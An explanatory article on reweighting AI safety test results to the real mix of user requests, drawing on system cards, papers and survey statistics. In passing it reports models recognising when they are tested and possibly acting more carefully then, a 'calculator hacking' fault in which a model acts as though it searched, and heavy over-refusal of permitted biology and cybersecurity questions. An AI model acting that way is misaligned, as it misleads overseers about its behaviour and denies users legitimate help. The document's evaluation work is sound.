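# Reweighting AI safety test results to the real mix of user requests

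## Why a safety test and real use give different rates

Reweighting a safety test means using its results to estimate how often an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, refuses or complies in everyday use. Developers want an assistant to help with almost all requests and decline a small class of them, such as requests for help with fraud or planning a violent attack. They test each new model for this before release and publish many of the results in a document called a system card.

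Safety tests usually contain a far higher proportion of harmful and borderline prompts than real traffic does, so the average refusal rate across a test is a poor guide to how often the model refuses in actual use. Survey statisticians have long used post-stratification to correct for samples that do not match the population. Here, it means measuring the refusal rate within each class of request, then averaging those rates weighted by each class's share of real traffic.

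### Prompts, responses and a grader

A safety test starts with a fixed set of prompts. A prompt can be a single message or a conversation up to the point where the assistant has to answer. The tester runs each prompt through the model, and a grader labels each response. The grader can be a person, a classifier (a program trained to sort text into classes) or another language model following written instructions. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub*, a web page of test results last updated in May 2025, describes an automatic grader that checks whether the model avoided output that breaks OpenAI's policy and whether it complied with a benign request.

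Those two checks correspond to the two errors an assistant can make. A wrongful refusal occurs when the assistant refuses a request it should have answered. Developers often call this "over-refusal", as Anthropic does in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Harmful compliance occurs when the assistant gives disallowed help in response to a harmful request. The wrongful refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the assistant refuses, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts for which it gives disallowed help.

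*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives examples of both wrongful refusal and unsafe compliance. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, wrongly refused to help a user set up a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech. When asked for reasons why pregnant women should have their partners make decisions for them, a small DeepSeek model gave an organised list of benefits, which the paper presents as unsafe compliance. Some readers would dispute that label. In a safety test, "harmful" always means disallowed under the tester's policy, and policies differ.

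Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found almost no correlation (−0.032) between how often a model wrongly refuses harmless prompts and how often it complies with harmful ones. On OR-Bench, a benchmark of borderline prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts and complied with 0.30% of the harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and complied with 29.71%. Airavata-7B had high rates of both errors, at 40.70% and 11.70%. An overall refusal rate, taken across harmless and harmful prompts together, is therefore hard to interpret even before considering real traffic. A high rate may mean that the model blocks harmful requests well, that it also blocks harmless ones, or just that the test contains many harmful prompts.

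### Tests that are hard on purpose

The main safety test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the Production Benchmarks, consists of conversations representative of difficult examples from production data, meaning what users actually send. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns in the card, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." The same sentence appears in the cards for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

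Developers build tests like that because the older ones stopped being informative. OpenAI describes its earlier standard evaluations as relatively saturated, meaning that models scored so well that the results no longer separated better models from worse ones. When nearly every model passes nearly every prompt, the tester learns more from the prompts that models still fail. A test made of those prompts is good for measuring progress from one model to the next but bad for estimating how often errors occur in real use, because its author selected the prompts for their tendency to produce errors.

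Two other tests in the Astra card carry similar warnings. One covers users under 18 and focuses on difficult and rare cases, and OpenAI cautions against reading its scores as estimates of how often the behaviours occur in typical use. The other measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training to refuse. Attacker models were told to write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says it is therefore unsurprising that those earlier models refused less often than Astra.

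OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows how large the gap can be. On challenging harassment prompts, the model's output was acceptable 82.2% of the time, so roughly one response in six broke the policy. For production-like traffic, OpenAI forecast that about 0.056% of conversation turns would potentially violate it. The forecast's denominator includes turns on every subject, most of which have nothing to do with harassment. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader who took the test's failure rate as the rate in daily use would overestimate it by a factor of several hundred.

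Refusal rates on public benchmarks also depend on the choice of prompts, even when every prompt is harmless. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3-8B wrongly refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts on OR-Bench, which were chosen because they superficially resemble dangerous requests. It refused 4.22% of the safe prompts on XSTest, which pairs them with unsafe prompts of similar structure, and 2.80% of the prompts on BOLD, a set of open-ended prompts about demographic groups derived from Wikipedia. The model was the same throughout, so the fourfold difference comes from the prompts.

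The public figures for Claude Fable 5 show a similar difference. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the model in June with safeguards that hand queries on some topics to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. Outside testers triggered them far more often. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing company Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long multi-step tasks, reported refusals on about 35% of tasks.

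These numbers do not contradict one another. Sessions, questions and tasks are different units, so their rates cannot be compared directly. Vals AI's figure also covers two subjects that the safeguards targeted, and most sessions presumably involve neither. Testers also had to decide what to count. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the answers from Opus 4.8 and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

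### The weights inside a pooled rate

Each request belongs to exactly one category, which statisticians call a stratum. The test mix is the share of test prompts in each category, fixed by whoever built the test. The request mix is the share of real deployment traffic in each category. The pooled rate is the total number of refusals in the test divided by the total number of test prompts.

The pooled rate looks like a figure with no weights in it, but it has them. Suppose that category 1 has n₁ test prompts and x₁ refusals, category 2 has n₂ and x₂, and so on, with N prompts altogether. Then:

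pooled rate = (x₁ + x₂ + …) / N = (n₁/N) × (x₁/n₁) + (n₂/N) × (x₂/n₂) + …

Each term on the right is a category's share of the test multiplied by the refusal rate within that category. The pooled rate is therefore an average weighted by the test mix. Any pooled rate has to use some set of weights, and by default they depend on how many prompts the test's author happened to write or collect in each category.

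Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) used simple pass/fail proportions as their main or only measure. They object that raw refusal rates treat all categories of harm as equally prevalent, when their prevalence in real queries differs by orders of magnitude. A pooled rate does this only if the test has the same number of prompts in each category; otherwise it weights each category by its share of the test prompts. To estimate real prevalence, they use WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots, where they report that sexual content accounts for about 5.9% of queries and self-harm for 0.05%. Yu and colleagues also recommend that testers write "observed frequency" or "empirical rate" instead of "probability", since a proportion of test prompts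 is easy to mistake for the chance of something going wrong in use.

The test mix can also distort comparisons within a single benchmark. Al Hasan and Biswas tested whether models refuse more often when a prompt mentions a particular demographic group. Models refuse toxic prompts more often, so a group that appears mostly in toxic prompts will have a high refusal rate even if the model treats all groups alike. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore recalculated each group's rate as if every group had the same proportion of toxic prompts. The correction reached 1.16% for Llama-3-8B and 2.16% for Teuken, a European model. These corrections are modest, but the mix of prompts usually differs much more between a safety test and live traffic than between groups in the same benchmark.

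### An invented example

The following example has four categories. Its model, test and traffic shares are invented, with round numbers that are easy to check.

- A, ordinary harmless requests, such as one to shorten a cover letter.
- B, requests that are harmless but look risky, such as one asking how to kill a process on a computer.
- C, plainly harmful requests, such as one for a message to frighten a neighbour into moving out.
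- D, harmful requests with an attempt to get round the model's rules, for instance the same threatening message presented as dialogue for a film.

| Category (invented example) | Test prompts | Test mix | Refusals | Request mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary harmless | 500 | 25% | 1 | 95% |
| B: harmless but risky-looking | 500 | 25% | 40 | 4.5% |
| C: plainly harmful | 600 | 30% | 582 | 0.45% |
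| D: harmful, with an attempt to get round the rules | 400 | 20% | 300 | 0.05% |
| Total | 2,000 | 100% | 923 | 100% |

To keep the arithmetic to one column of counts, this example treats every non-refusal in C and D as harmful compliance. Real graders are often more careful, because a model can respond to a harmful request without giving the harmful part. Al Hasan and Biswas use a separate label, safe compliance, for a helpful response that does no harm. OpenAI's main measure for Astra is the safe completion rate, which depends on whether the response and actions were disallowed, not on whether the model refused. Graders of this kind would find some of the non-refusals in C and D acceptable.

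In the invented test, the model refused 923 of 2,000 prompts, a pooled refusal rate of 46.15%. It refused 41 of the 1,000 harmless prompts in A and B, so the wrongful refusal rate is 4.1%. It failed to refuse 118 of the 1,000 harmful prompts in C and D (18 in C and 100 in D), so the harmful compliance rate is 11.8%.

The weights are visible once the overall figure is taken apart. The model refused 0.2% of the prompts in A, 8% in B, 97% in C and 75% in D, and

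0.25 × 0.2% + 0.25 × 8% + 0.30 × 97% + 0.20 × 75% = 46.15%.

Even when harmless and harmful prompts are scored separately, each rate still depends on the mix of prompts within it. The 4.1% weights 0.2% and 8% equally only because the author wrote 500 prompts each for A and B, and an author could choose a different split in good faith. With 900 prompts in A and 100 in B, the same model would have a wrongful refusal rate of about 1%, and with the reverse, about 7.2%. Similarly, the harmful compliance rate would be 5.2% with 900 prompts in C and 100 in D, and 22.8% with the reverse.

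Copying the request mix into the test would remove the discrepancy, but it would leave too few harmful prompts to measure how the model handles them. A test of 2,000 prompts in proportion to the invented traffic would have 1,900 prompts in A, 90 in B, nine in C and one in D. A tester cannot learn from one prompt how a model handles attempts to get round its rules. The test mix in the table is sensible for its purpose because it has a larger share of harmful prompts than the traffic does.

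The invented test's mix of prompts is still very different from real traffic. Half of the test prompts are harmful, compared with one in 200 real requests. Category D makes up a fifth of the test but only one in 2,000 real requests. Category A, where the model almost never refuses, makes up a quarter of the test and 95% of real requests. If the model behaves the same way within each category as it did on the test, what would the rates of 46.15%, 4.1% and 11.8% become in real traffic?

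## The post-stratified rate and what it assumes

In the invented example, the overall refusal rate drops from 46.15% of test prompts to 1.02% of real requests. The wrongful refusal rate drops from 4.1% to 0.55% of harmless requests, and the harmful compliance rate from 11.8% to 5.2% of harmful ones. Both sets of figures use the same refusal rates for the four categories and differ only in the weights.

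### The calculation

The formula is a case of the law of total probability. Because every request belongs to exactly one category, the chance that the model refuses a randomly chosen request is the chance that the request comes from category 1 times the chance that the model refuses a category 1 request, plus the same product for category 2, and so on. Write w for a category's share of the request mix and p for the model's refusal rate on real requests in that category. The refusal rate in deployment, R, is

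R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … = Σ wₖpₖ

where k runs over the categories.

Nothing in that equation is an estimate yet. A tester turns it into one by taking the shares from data on real traffic and replacing each pₖ with the rate in the test, xₖ/nₖ, which is refusals divided by prompts in category k. The result is the post-stratified rate. The pooled rate has the same form, with the test mix as weights. In the invented example, the post-stratified refusal rate is

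0.95 × 0.2% + 0.045 × 8% + 0.0045 × 97% + 0.0005 × 75% = 1.024%.

The same sum works for any yes-or-no outcome. The harmful compliance rate is zero in A and B by definition, 3% in C and 25% in D. Counts per 100,000 real requests show how much each group adds to each total.

| Category (invented example) | Requests | Refusal rate in the test | Refusals | Wrongful refusals | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
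| A: ordinary harmless | 95,000 | 0.2% | 190 | 190 | 0 |
| B: harmless but risky-looking | 4,500 | 8% | 360 | 360 | 0 |
| C: plainly harmful | 450 | 97% | 436.5 | 0 | 13.5 |
| D: harmful, with an attempt to get round the rules | 50 | 75% | 37.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 1,024 | 550 | 26 |

On the test, 41 of the model's 923 refusals were wrongful, or about 4%. In traffic the figure is 550 of 1,024, or 54%. Someone who read only the test results could reasonably conclude that this model seldom refuses without good cause, when more than half of its refusals in use would be mistakes. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1, so even a low refusal rate among them produces a lot of refusals. (The 190 in category A all come from one refused prompt in 500, so that entry is very uncertain.)

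### Per request or per harmful request

The wrongful refusal rate is nearly the same whether the tester divides by all requests or only by harmless ones, because 99.5% of the invented traffic is harmless. But the harmful compliance rate is 200 times higher when the tester divides only by harmful requests. The model gives harmful help in 26 of every 100,000 requests, or 0.026%. Only 500 of those requests are harmful, so it gives harmful help in 5.2% of harmful requests.

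The rate per request measures how much harmful help the assistant gives in total. At ten million requests a day, an invented figure, it comes to 2,600 harmful answers a day. The rate per harmful request measures how likely someone who asks for something harmful is to get it. If harmful requests doubled and kept the same split between C and D, the rate per request would double to 52 per 100,000, while the rate per harmful request would stay at 5.2%. A product that attracts few harmful requests can therefore have a very low rate per request even if its model is poor at declining them.

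Both rates depend on the mix of harmful requests. If attempts to get round the rules grew from a tenth of harmful requests to half, and the total number of harmful requests stayed the same, harmful compliance would rise to 70 per 100,000 requests, or 14% of harmful requests.

Developers who measure production traffic usually report the first kind of rate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a June 2026 OpenAI paper, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 broke the harassment policy in 63.4 of every 100,000 assistant turns and the extremism policy in 4.6. The extremism figure may be lower because the model handles extremism better or because fewer people bring it up. We can't tell which from these two numbers alone, because each is the share of turns that involve the topic multiplied by the violation rate on those turns.

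### Origins in survey statistics and epidemiology

The English statistician Arthur Bowley described dividing a population into strata and drawing a random sample from each in proportion to its size. In *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934), Jerzy Neyman dropped the proportionality requirement almost in passing, and this is the step safety testers depend on most. It lets a survey take as many people from a small group as from a large one, then weight each group's result by its share of the population. The invented test does the same when it draws a fifth of its prompts from a category that makes up one request in 2,000.

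In 1952 Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson gave a general rule for samples in which some units were more likely to be selected than others, which is to divide each observation by its probability of selection. A person with a one in 1,000 chance of selection then stands for 1,000 people. Lumley (2008), in *Post-stratification and calibration*, notes that this estimator is inefficient when the analyst has further information about the whole population, such as the size of each group, which post-stratification uses. Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman (2021), in *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data*, show that when the selection probabilities are unknown, an analyst can estimate them by the fraction of each group that was sampled, and that dividing each observation by that fraction gives the post-stratified estimate.

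Holt and Smith argued in 1979 that the precision of a post-stratified estimate should be judged from the category counts the survey actually obtained, rather than from all the counts it might have obtained. Little (1993), in *Post-Stratification*, derived the same estimate from a Bayesian model, which let him modify it for small samples by borrowing information across categories. He also wrote the method as a weight on each case, equal to the category's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the invented example, that weight is 3.8 for a prompt in A (95% divided by 25%) and 0.0025 for a prompt in D, so one result in A counts as much as 1,520 results in D.

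Epidemiologists call the same arithmetic direct standardisation. Death rates rise steeply with age, so a country with an old population can have a higher overall death rate than a younger country even if its death rate is lower at every age. To compare the two, an epidemiologist averages each country's death rates across age bands, weighting them by the age structure of one standard population. That population can be fictional, because the purpose is comparison. Similarly, a tester can compare two models by applying the same request mix to both, even an outdated one. But to forecast how often either model will refuse next month, the tester needs the mix of requests that model will receive.

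### Stratified or post-stratified

Strictly speaking, most safety tests are stratified samples, not post-stratified ones. Kolenikov (2016), in *Post-stratification or non-response adjustment?*, explains that stratification uses facts available before sampling, while post-stratification uses facts that the survey itself collects. Opinion polls use post-stratification because a pollster dialling random numbers learns each person's sex only once they answer. Gelman (2007), in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, gives the example of seven CBS polls from the week before the 1988 US presidential election. All seven had the same design and target population, but the weight for a man relative to a woman ranged from 1.10 to 1.27 because each poll happened to reach a different proportion of men.

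The invented test has a preset number of prompts in each category, which makes it stratified. A tester who drew 2,000 random conversations from the public WildChat collection and sorted them into categories afterwards would be post-stratifying. Gelman treats classical stratification as a special case of post-stratification because the formula is the same however the category sizes arose. Calling the invented test's rate "post-stratified" therefore doesn't affect the estimate, though the distinction matters for its standard error.

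Post-stratification requires the size of every category. Kolenikov objects that surveyors often use the word for methods that need less information. For example, a tester who knows what share of requests is in Spanish and what share concerns medicine, but not what share is both, cannot post-stratify on language and topic together.

Safety tests depart from Neyman's scheme in a more serious way, because test authors write their prompts or pick them for a reason instead of drawing them at random within each stratum.

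### The same-rate assumption

The formula calls for each category's rate on real requests, and the test supplies a rate on test prompts. Let qₖ be the rate that the tester would find in category k with an unlimited supply of prompts written or chosen in the same way. The same-rate assumption is that

qₖ = pₖ for every category k in the request mix.

Ben-Michael and colleagues state the survey version in nearly the same terms: within each cell, the expected average among respondents equals the average for everyone in the cell.

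The assumption is about averages, so individual prompts may be easier or harder than real requests as long as the differences cancel out. It also applies to each outcome separately. If the grader distinguishes safe answers from harmful ones, the assumption could hold for refusals but fail for harmful compliance.

The assumption behind the post-stratified rate would be guaranteed to hold if the tester drew prompts at random from the real requests in each category and the model answered them under deployment conditions. The preceding conversation, instructions, tools and filters would all have to be the same, as would the grader judging the result.

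The estimate also requires coverage, meaning that each category must have some chance of appearing in the test. A test made up only of harmful and borderline prompts gives no rate for category A, and traffic data cannot supply one. The paper introducing *balance*, Meta's software for weighting surveys, gives the example of a survey meant to cover North America that reaches people only in the United States (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023). Reweighting the American answers cannot make them represent Canada.

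Results on public benchmarks show that the same-rate assumption cannot hold for every reasonable test. The harmless prompts in OR-Bench and those in XSTest could both serve as category B, but in tests by Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the OR-Bench prompts and 4.22% of the XSTest prompts. With category B's invented share of 4.5%, those rates imply about 500 and 190 wrongful refusals per 100,000 requests, and at most one of these figures can be right.

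### How test prompts differ from real requests

Difficulty is the most common reason for a mismatch. When a tester keeps a prompt because earlier models failed on it, the tester is selecting the sample by outcome. Surveys have the same problem when people's answers affect whether they respond. Sarig and colleagues recount the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936, which received about 2.4 million replies and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won 62% of the vote. The magazine's mailing lists left out many poorer voters, but researchers attribute more of the error to who replied, because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to return the form. Weighting the replies by income or region could have corrected for the mailing lists, but not for Roosevelt's opponents being keener to reply than their neighbours with the same income.

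Williams and colleagues compare OpenAI's test results on challenging prompts with production rates. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, unsafe responses to the sexual-content prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the production rate in that category rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns. A reweighted estimate that held the share of sexual content constant would have predicted a fall, but that share may have changed between the two models. Another case is harder to explain by changes in traffic. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe responses to the challenging prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, yet its production rate in that category was 11.4 per 100,000 turns. A test rate of zero stays zero under any weight. The test may have measured zero only because it had too few prompts, but reweighting cannot correct an error in the measured rate.

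A missing conversation history can change both the model's answer and the request's category. In OpenAI's self-harm and violence tests of GPT-6 Astra, harmful intent typically becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. The last message alone would look like a harmless request and fall into category A or B. History also matters for category D. OpenAI tests Astra against attackers that read the model's answers and change their strategy over several turns, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt within a set budget. A fixed prompt tests only one attempt, with no follow-up.

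Real chat logs do not fully solve this. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that about 67% of the roughly 100,000 WildChat conversations they sampled had two user turns or fewer. A tester who relies on such logs will learn little about how a model behaves late in a long conversation.

### How test conditions differ from deployment

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to classify each one as a test or as real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, against 5.38% of those from production. The model's reasoning suggested that it recognised the tests by obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

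That result is weaker evidence about refusals than it first appears, because the tests measured scheming, cheating on tasks, coding and mathematics, not refusals. A model that can spot a test when asked also may not act on that knowledge. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in 26.8% of the scheming tests, 1.2% of the cheating tests and 0.018% of production conversations. If a model becomes more careful when it suspects a test, the measured rate of harmful compliance will be too low, and reweighting will carry that error into the estimate for deployment.

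Filters usually have the opposite effect, making harmful answers rarer in production than the estimate suggests. OpenAI ran Astra's main safety tests without system-level safeguards, to check the model's own behaviour, but its products add safeguards such as classifiers. For the same reason, OpenAI expects production rates for GPT-5.5 to be lower than the model-only forecasts in its system card. In the invented example, a filter that stopped half of the harmful answers would cut harmful compliance from 26 to 13 per 100,000. It would probably also stop some harmless requests, as Anthropic expected of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and so raise wrongful refusals above the 550 in the table. Sheahan and Carroll avoided this mismatch by leaving all safeguards on in both settings they compared.

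The right answer can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more readily when a user is flagged as potentially high-risk, and to apply stricter limits on some subjects for users thought to be under 18. A test that sends every prompt as an anonymous adult measures only how Astra responds to that kind of user, while deployment includes a mix of users.

Differences in conditions can distort the estimated rate more than differences in prompts. Williams and colleagues took real conversations from an earlier model's traffic and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, so the prompts came from actual use. They still badly underestimated one fault, "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but production had 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of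 their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the live product. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

### Three sources of error

Let vₖ be the tester's estimate of the true share wₖ. The gap between the post-stratified rate and the true rate in deployment then splits exactly into three sums:

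Σ vₖ(xₖ/nₖ) − Σ wₖpₖ = Σ vₖ(xₖ/nₖ − qₖ) + Σ vₖ(qₖ − pₖ) + Σ (vₖ − wₖ)pₖ

The first sum on the right is sampling error, which comes from chance in which prompts ended up in the test and how the model answered them. It shrinks as the tester adds prompts. The last sum is error in the request mix, which shrinks with better traffic data. The middle sum is the error that arises when the same-rate assumption fails, and neither more prompts nor better traffic data reduces it. Reweighting cannot correct it either, because it changes only the v's, and this error comes from the difference between q and p.

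Suppose the tester in the invented example chose the prompts in B because older models had refused them, and the model refuses only 2% of real requests in B, not 8%. True wrongful refusals would then be 280 per 100,000, about half the estimate of 550. Testing ten times as many prompts chosen in the same way would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong number, much as the *Literary Digest* did with its 2.4 million replies.

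The three errors can also offset one another. A test with unusually hard prompts and no filters might overstate harmful compliance, while a traffic estimate that missed half of the harmful requests would understate it, and the forecast could end up close to the deployed rate by accident. One close match between the two is therefore weak evidence that each part of the forecast is right.

Redrawing the categories can reduce errors that reweighting alone cannot. For example, category B in the test might have many questions about killing computer processes and few about doses of medicine, while real traffic has the reverse. Splitting B in two turns part of the error from assuming the same rate in both into a difference in mix, which weights can correct. Finer cells make the same-rate assumption more plausible but leave fewer observations in each, as Ben-Michael and colleagues describe. When they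 divided voters by eight characteristics, they had 12,347 possible combinations for a poll of 2,062 people, and the cells with at least one respondent covered less than a quarter of the population.

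## Defining the categories of request

To reweight a safety test, a tester has to sort the test prompts and the real traffic into the same categories. Researchers and developers have published many lists of safety categories, but mostly for other purposes, such as filtering a model's output or checking it against a law. Few of those lists suit reweighting without changes.

### Every request in exactly one category

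Categories must not overlap, because a request that belongs to two of them counts twice in the weighted average. The categories in OpenAI's moderation classifier, a tool that flags text by type of harm, overlap by design. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) reproduces their definitions, which include one category for harassment and another for harassment that also involves violence or serious harm. Every message in the second category therefore belongs to the first. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier version of the classifier on the chats in *WildChat*, and it flagged 6.05% of users' messages. The shares for its five categories add up to 7.61%, probably because some messages carried more than one flag.

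When a request fits more than one category, an order of priority determines where it goes. In the invented example, a threatening message presented as film dialogue is both plainly harmful (C) and an attempt to get round the rules (D). It goes into D because D takes priority over C.

The categories must also cover all traffic, including the harmless requests that safety researchers have little reason to study. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has 5,694 prompts in 314 categories, based on risks named in eight government regulations and 16 company policies. A request to shorten a cover letter fits none of these categories. Yet in a sample of WildChat conversations, Zhao and colleagues found that 61.9% opened with a request for help with writing, 13.6% for analysis or explanation, and 6.7% for code.

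Such a gap can badly distort the estimate. If the tester in the invented example dropped category A and rescaled the other three shares to total 100%, the overall refusal rate would be 16.7% instead of 1.02%. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that filter harmful requests and responses, avoids the problem by including a benign category alongside its 11 categories of harm. A category labelled "other" would also work if the test included prompts from that category.

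"All traffic" means all the traffic the estimate claims to describe. Williams and colleagues left out conversations with file attachments because their software could not process them, and they say their production rates best represent the remaining traffic. A tester whose prompts are all plain text should either narrow the claim in the same way or add a category for requests with files.

### Labels from the request, not the answer

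A request's category must not depend on how the model answers it. Suppose the tester in the invented example looked for category C in real traffic by searching for harmful answers. The model refuses 436.5 of the 450 plainly harmful requests in every 100,000, so the tester would find only 13.5. Multiplying that share by the 3% harmful compliance rate from the test would count the refusals twice and give 0.4 harmful answers per 100,000 requests instead of the correct 13.5.

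Most published safety categories make this mistake likely because they describe outputs. Egal and Taskin examined 174 categories from 17 classifiers, benchmarks and policies. Of the 144 definitions they could code reliably, 104 describe what the model produces, 25 what the user intends, and 15 the user's own situation. The definitions of all 14 categories in Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, begin with the word "responses". *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for harmful reasoning, likewise finds that existing lists typically sort outputs by topic or simply as safe or unsafe.

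The count of 104 is probably somewhat high for this purpose. It includes 12 of the 13 categories in OpenAI's classifier, whose definitions refer to "content", which covers user messages as well as model replies. Zhao and colleagues ran the classifier on both.

Many output categories are also easy to convert into request categories. "Responses that encourage violent crime" can become "requests for help with violent crime". Llama Guard's elections category is harder to convert because it covers responses with factually incorrect information about electoral systems. A voter who asks when the polls close is making a harmless request, and the answer falls into the category only if the model gets the time wrong. The tester would need a category for questions about voting, and would measure how often the model answers them incorrectly.

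The label can depend on everything before the answer, including the model's own earlier replies, and on the user's intent where the text reveals it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper, sorts prompts by topic and by intent, for example into malicious requests and dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad ends. Its new training method notably improved safety on dual-use prompts about illicit activity and on malicious prompts about hate, so intent can matter within a topic. But if a locksmith's apprentice and a burglar send the same question about a lock, both requests have to go into the same category.

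### The same rule for test and traffic

Test prompts and real traffic often get their labels from different places. A test prompt is in category B because its author wrote it for B, but a classifier usually labels the traffic. If the classifier reacts to the word "kill", it will put a user's question about killing a computer process into C. The tester would then treat such questions as harmful requests and apply B's 8% refusal rate to a group that no longer includes them.

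Two reasonable classifiers can disagree a great deal. Zhao and colleagues also ran Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, on WildChat. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of users' messages and the OpenAI classifier flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. Most of the messages that only one classifier flagged turned out to be toxic when the researchers checked them, so neither classifier was simply wrong. Still, a refusal rate measured on one classifier's category should not be weighted by the share of messages that the other classifier flags.

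The remedy is to label both sets with the same classifier, ignoring the category the test's author intended, and to check its labels against people's. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach at the company T-Tech, used for a benchmark of answer quality drawn from about 100,000 monthly requests to its internal AI platform. A language model assigned each request a task type, such as summarisation or information extraction, and agreed with the human consensus in 90.6% to 99.6% of cases. Labels for harm are probably harder to agree on than labels for tasks.

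### Similar enough within a category

The same-rate assumption puts a further demand on the categories, and a small calculation shows how strict it is. Suppose that a category contains several kinds of request, and that the model refuses each kind at the same rate in the test and in real use. Write tⱼ for the share of kind j among the category's test prompts, uⱼ for its share among the category's real requests, and rⱼ for its refusal rate. The category's error is then

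q − p = Σ (tⱼ − uⱼ) rⱼ

where q is the category's refusal rate on test prompts and p its rate on real requests. The error is zero if the kinds have the same shares in both places. It is also zero if the model refuses every kind equally often, because the differences in share add up to nothing. A category can therefore hold very different requests without harm, as long as the test has them in roughly the right proportions.

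Category B in the invented example, with its questions about computer processes and doses of medicine, could fail on both counts. Suppose that 400 of its 500 test prompts are about processes and the model refuses eight of them (2%), while the other 100 are about medicine and it refuses 32 (32%), for 40 refusals in all. If real requests in B have the opposite proportions, the true refusal rate is

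0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 32% = 26%

and wrongful refusals come to 1,360 per 100,000 requests, not 550.

Real models do vary this much within a category. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, all 22 models mostly refused to write hate speech about people's age, but many refused much less often when it was about gender, occupation or genetic information. In the self-injury category, models generally refused prompts about cutting less often than prompts about suicide or eating disorders. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which prompts all labelled "violent wrongdoing" separated into distinct groups, such as practical planning and fictional role-play. A request for a violent story calls for a different answer than a request for a violent plan, and a test's author decides the proportion of each.

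### Coarse or fine

Splitting a category like B reduces this bias but leaves fewer prompts in each category. AIR-Bench sorts its 5,694 prompts into categories at four levels of detail. The average is 356 prompts per category at the level with 16 categories, 127 at the level with 45, and 18 at the finest level, which has 314. In a category with 18 prompts, one more or one fewer refusal changes the refusal rate by more than five percentage points. The prompts are also less varied than their number suggests, because Zeng and colleagues wrote only five to ten basic prompts per category and produced the rest by rewriting them in uncommon dialects or adding appeals to authority.

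Fine categories also make it harder to estimate each category's share of traffic. A category that makes up one request in 2,000, as D does, will appear about five times in 10,000 labelled messages.

Designers of safety tests use different levels of detail. *BELLS-O* rejects existing lists of more than 50 categories as too detailed for its purpose. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), who test chatbots for Singapore's Government Technology Agency, advise splitting a category only if its parts need different countermeasures. That advice suits a team deciding what to fix, but reweighting needs a different criterion. By the formula above, splitting a category helps only if the model refuses the parts at different rates and the test mixes them in different proportions from real traffic. Two kinds of fraud that need different countermeasures can therefore stay in one category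 if the model refuses both equally often.

Each further way of splitting requests also multiplies the number of combinations. Four categories, five languages, three ranges of conversation length and three products make 180 combinations, so a test of 2,000 prompts would have about 11 for each. A tester can merge sparse categories afterwards, but it is better to start with only the one or two divisions that matter most.

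### Grouping prompts by difficulty

Difficulty is a strong candidate for defining categories, since test authors often choose prompts that earlier models got wrong. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) developed a way to group prompts by difficulty, though for tests of ability rather than safety. They had language models rewrite benchmark questions in the styles of 1,200 invented people, then discarded any version that had lost information needed for the answer. Easy questions might survive this filter more often than hard ones, which would make the remaining set too easy.

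To correct for that, Truong and colleagues gave each original question a difficulty score, its average result over the ten models in the study. Averaging prevents a question from counting as hard just because one model struggles with it. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the questions into ten groups, each containing questions with similar scores. They then calculated a model's result within each group and weighted those results by each group's share of the original benchmark.

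Their weights restore the mix of the original benchmark, which may not resemble real traffic. They also had a score for every original question, but a safety tester would need scores for real requests too. Getting those scores means running several models on the real requests, and a tester who has access to them could run the new model on them instead. A developer could use its logs, which may already show whether the previous model refused each request.

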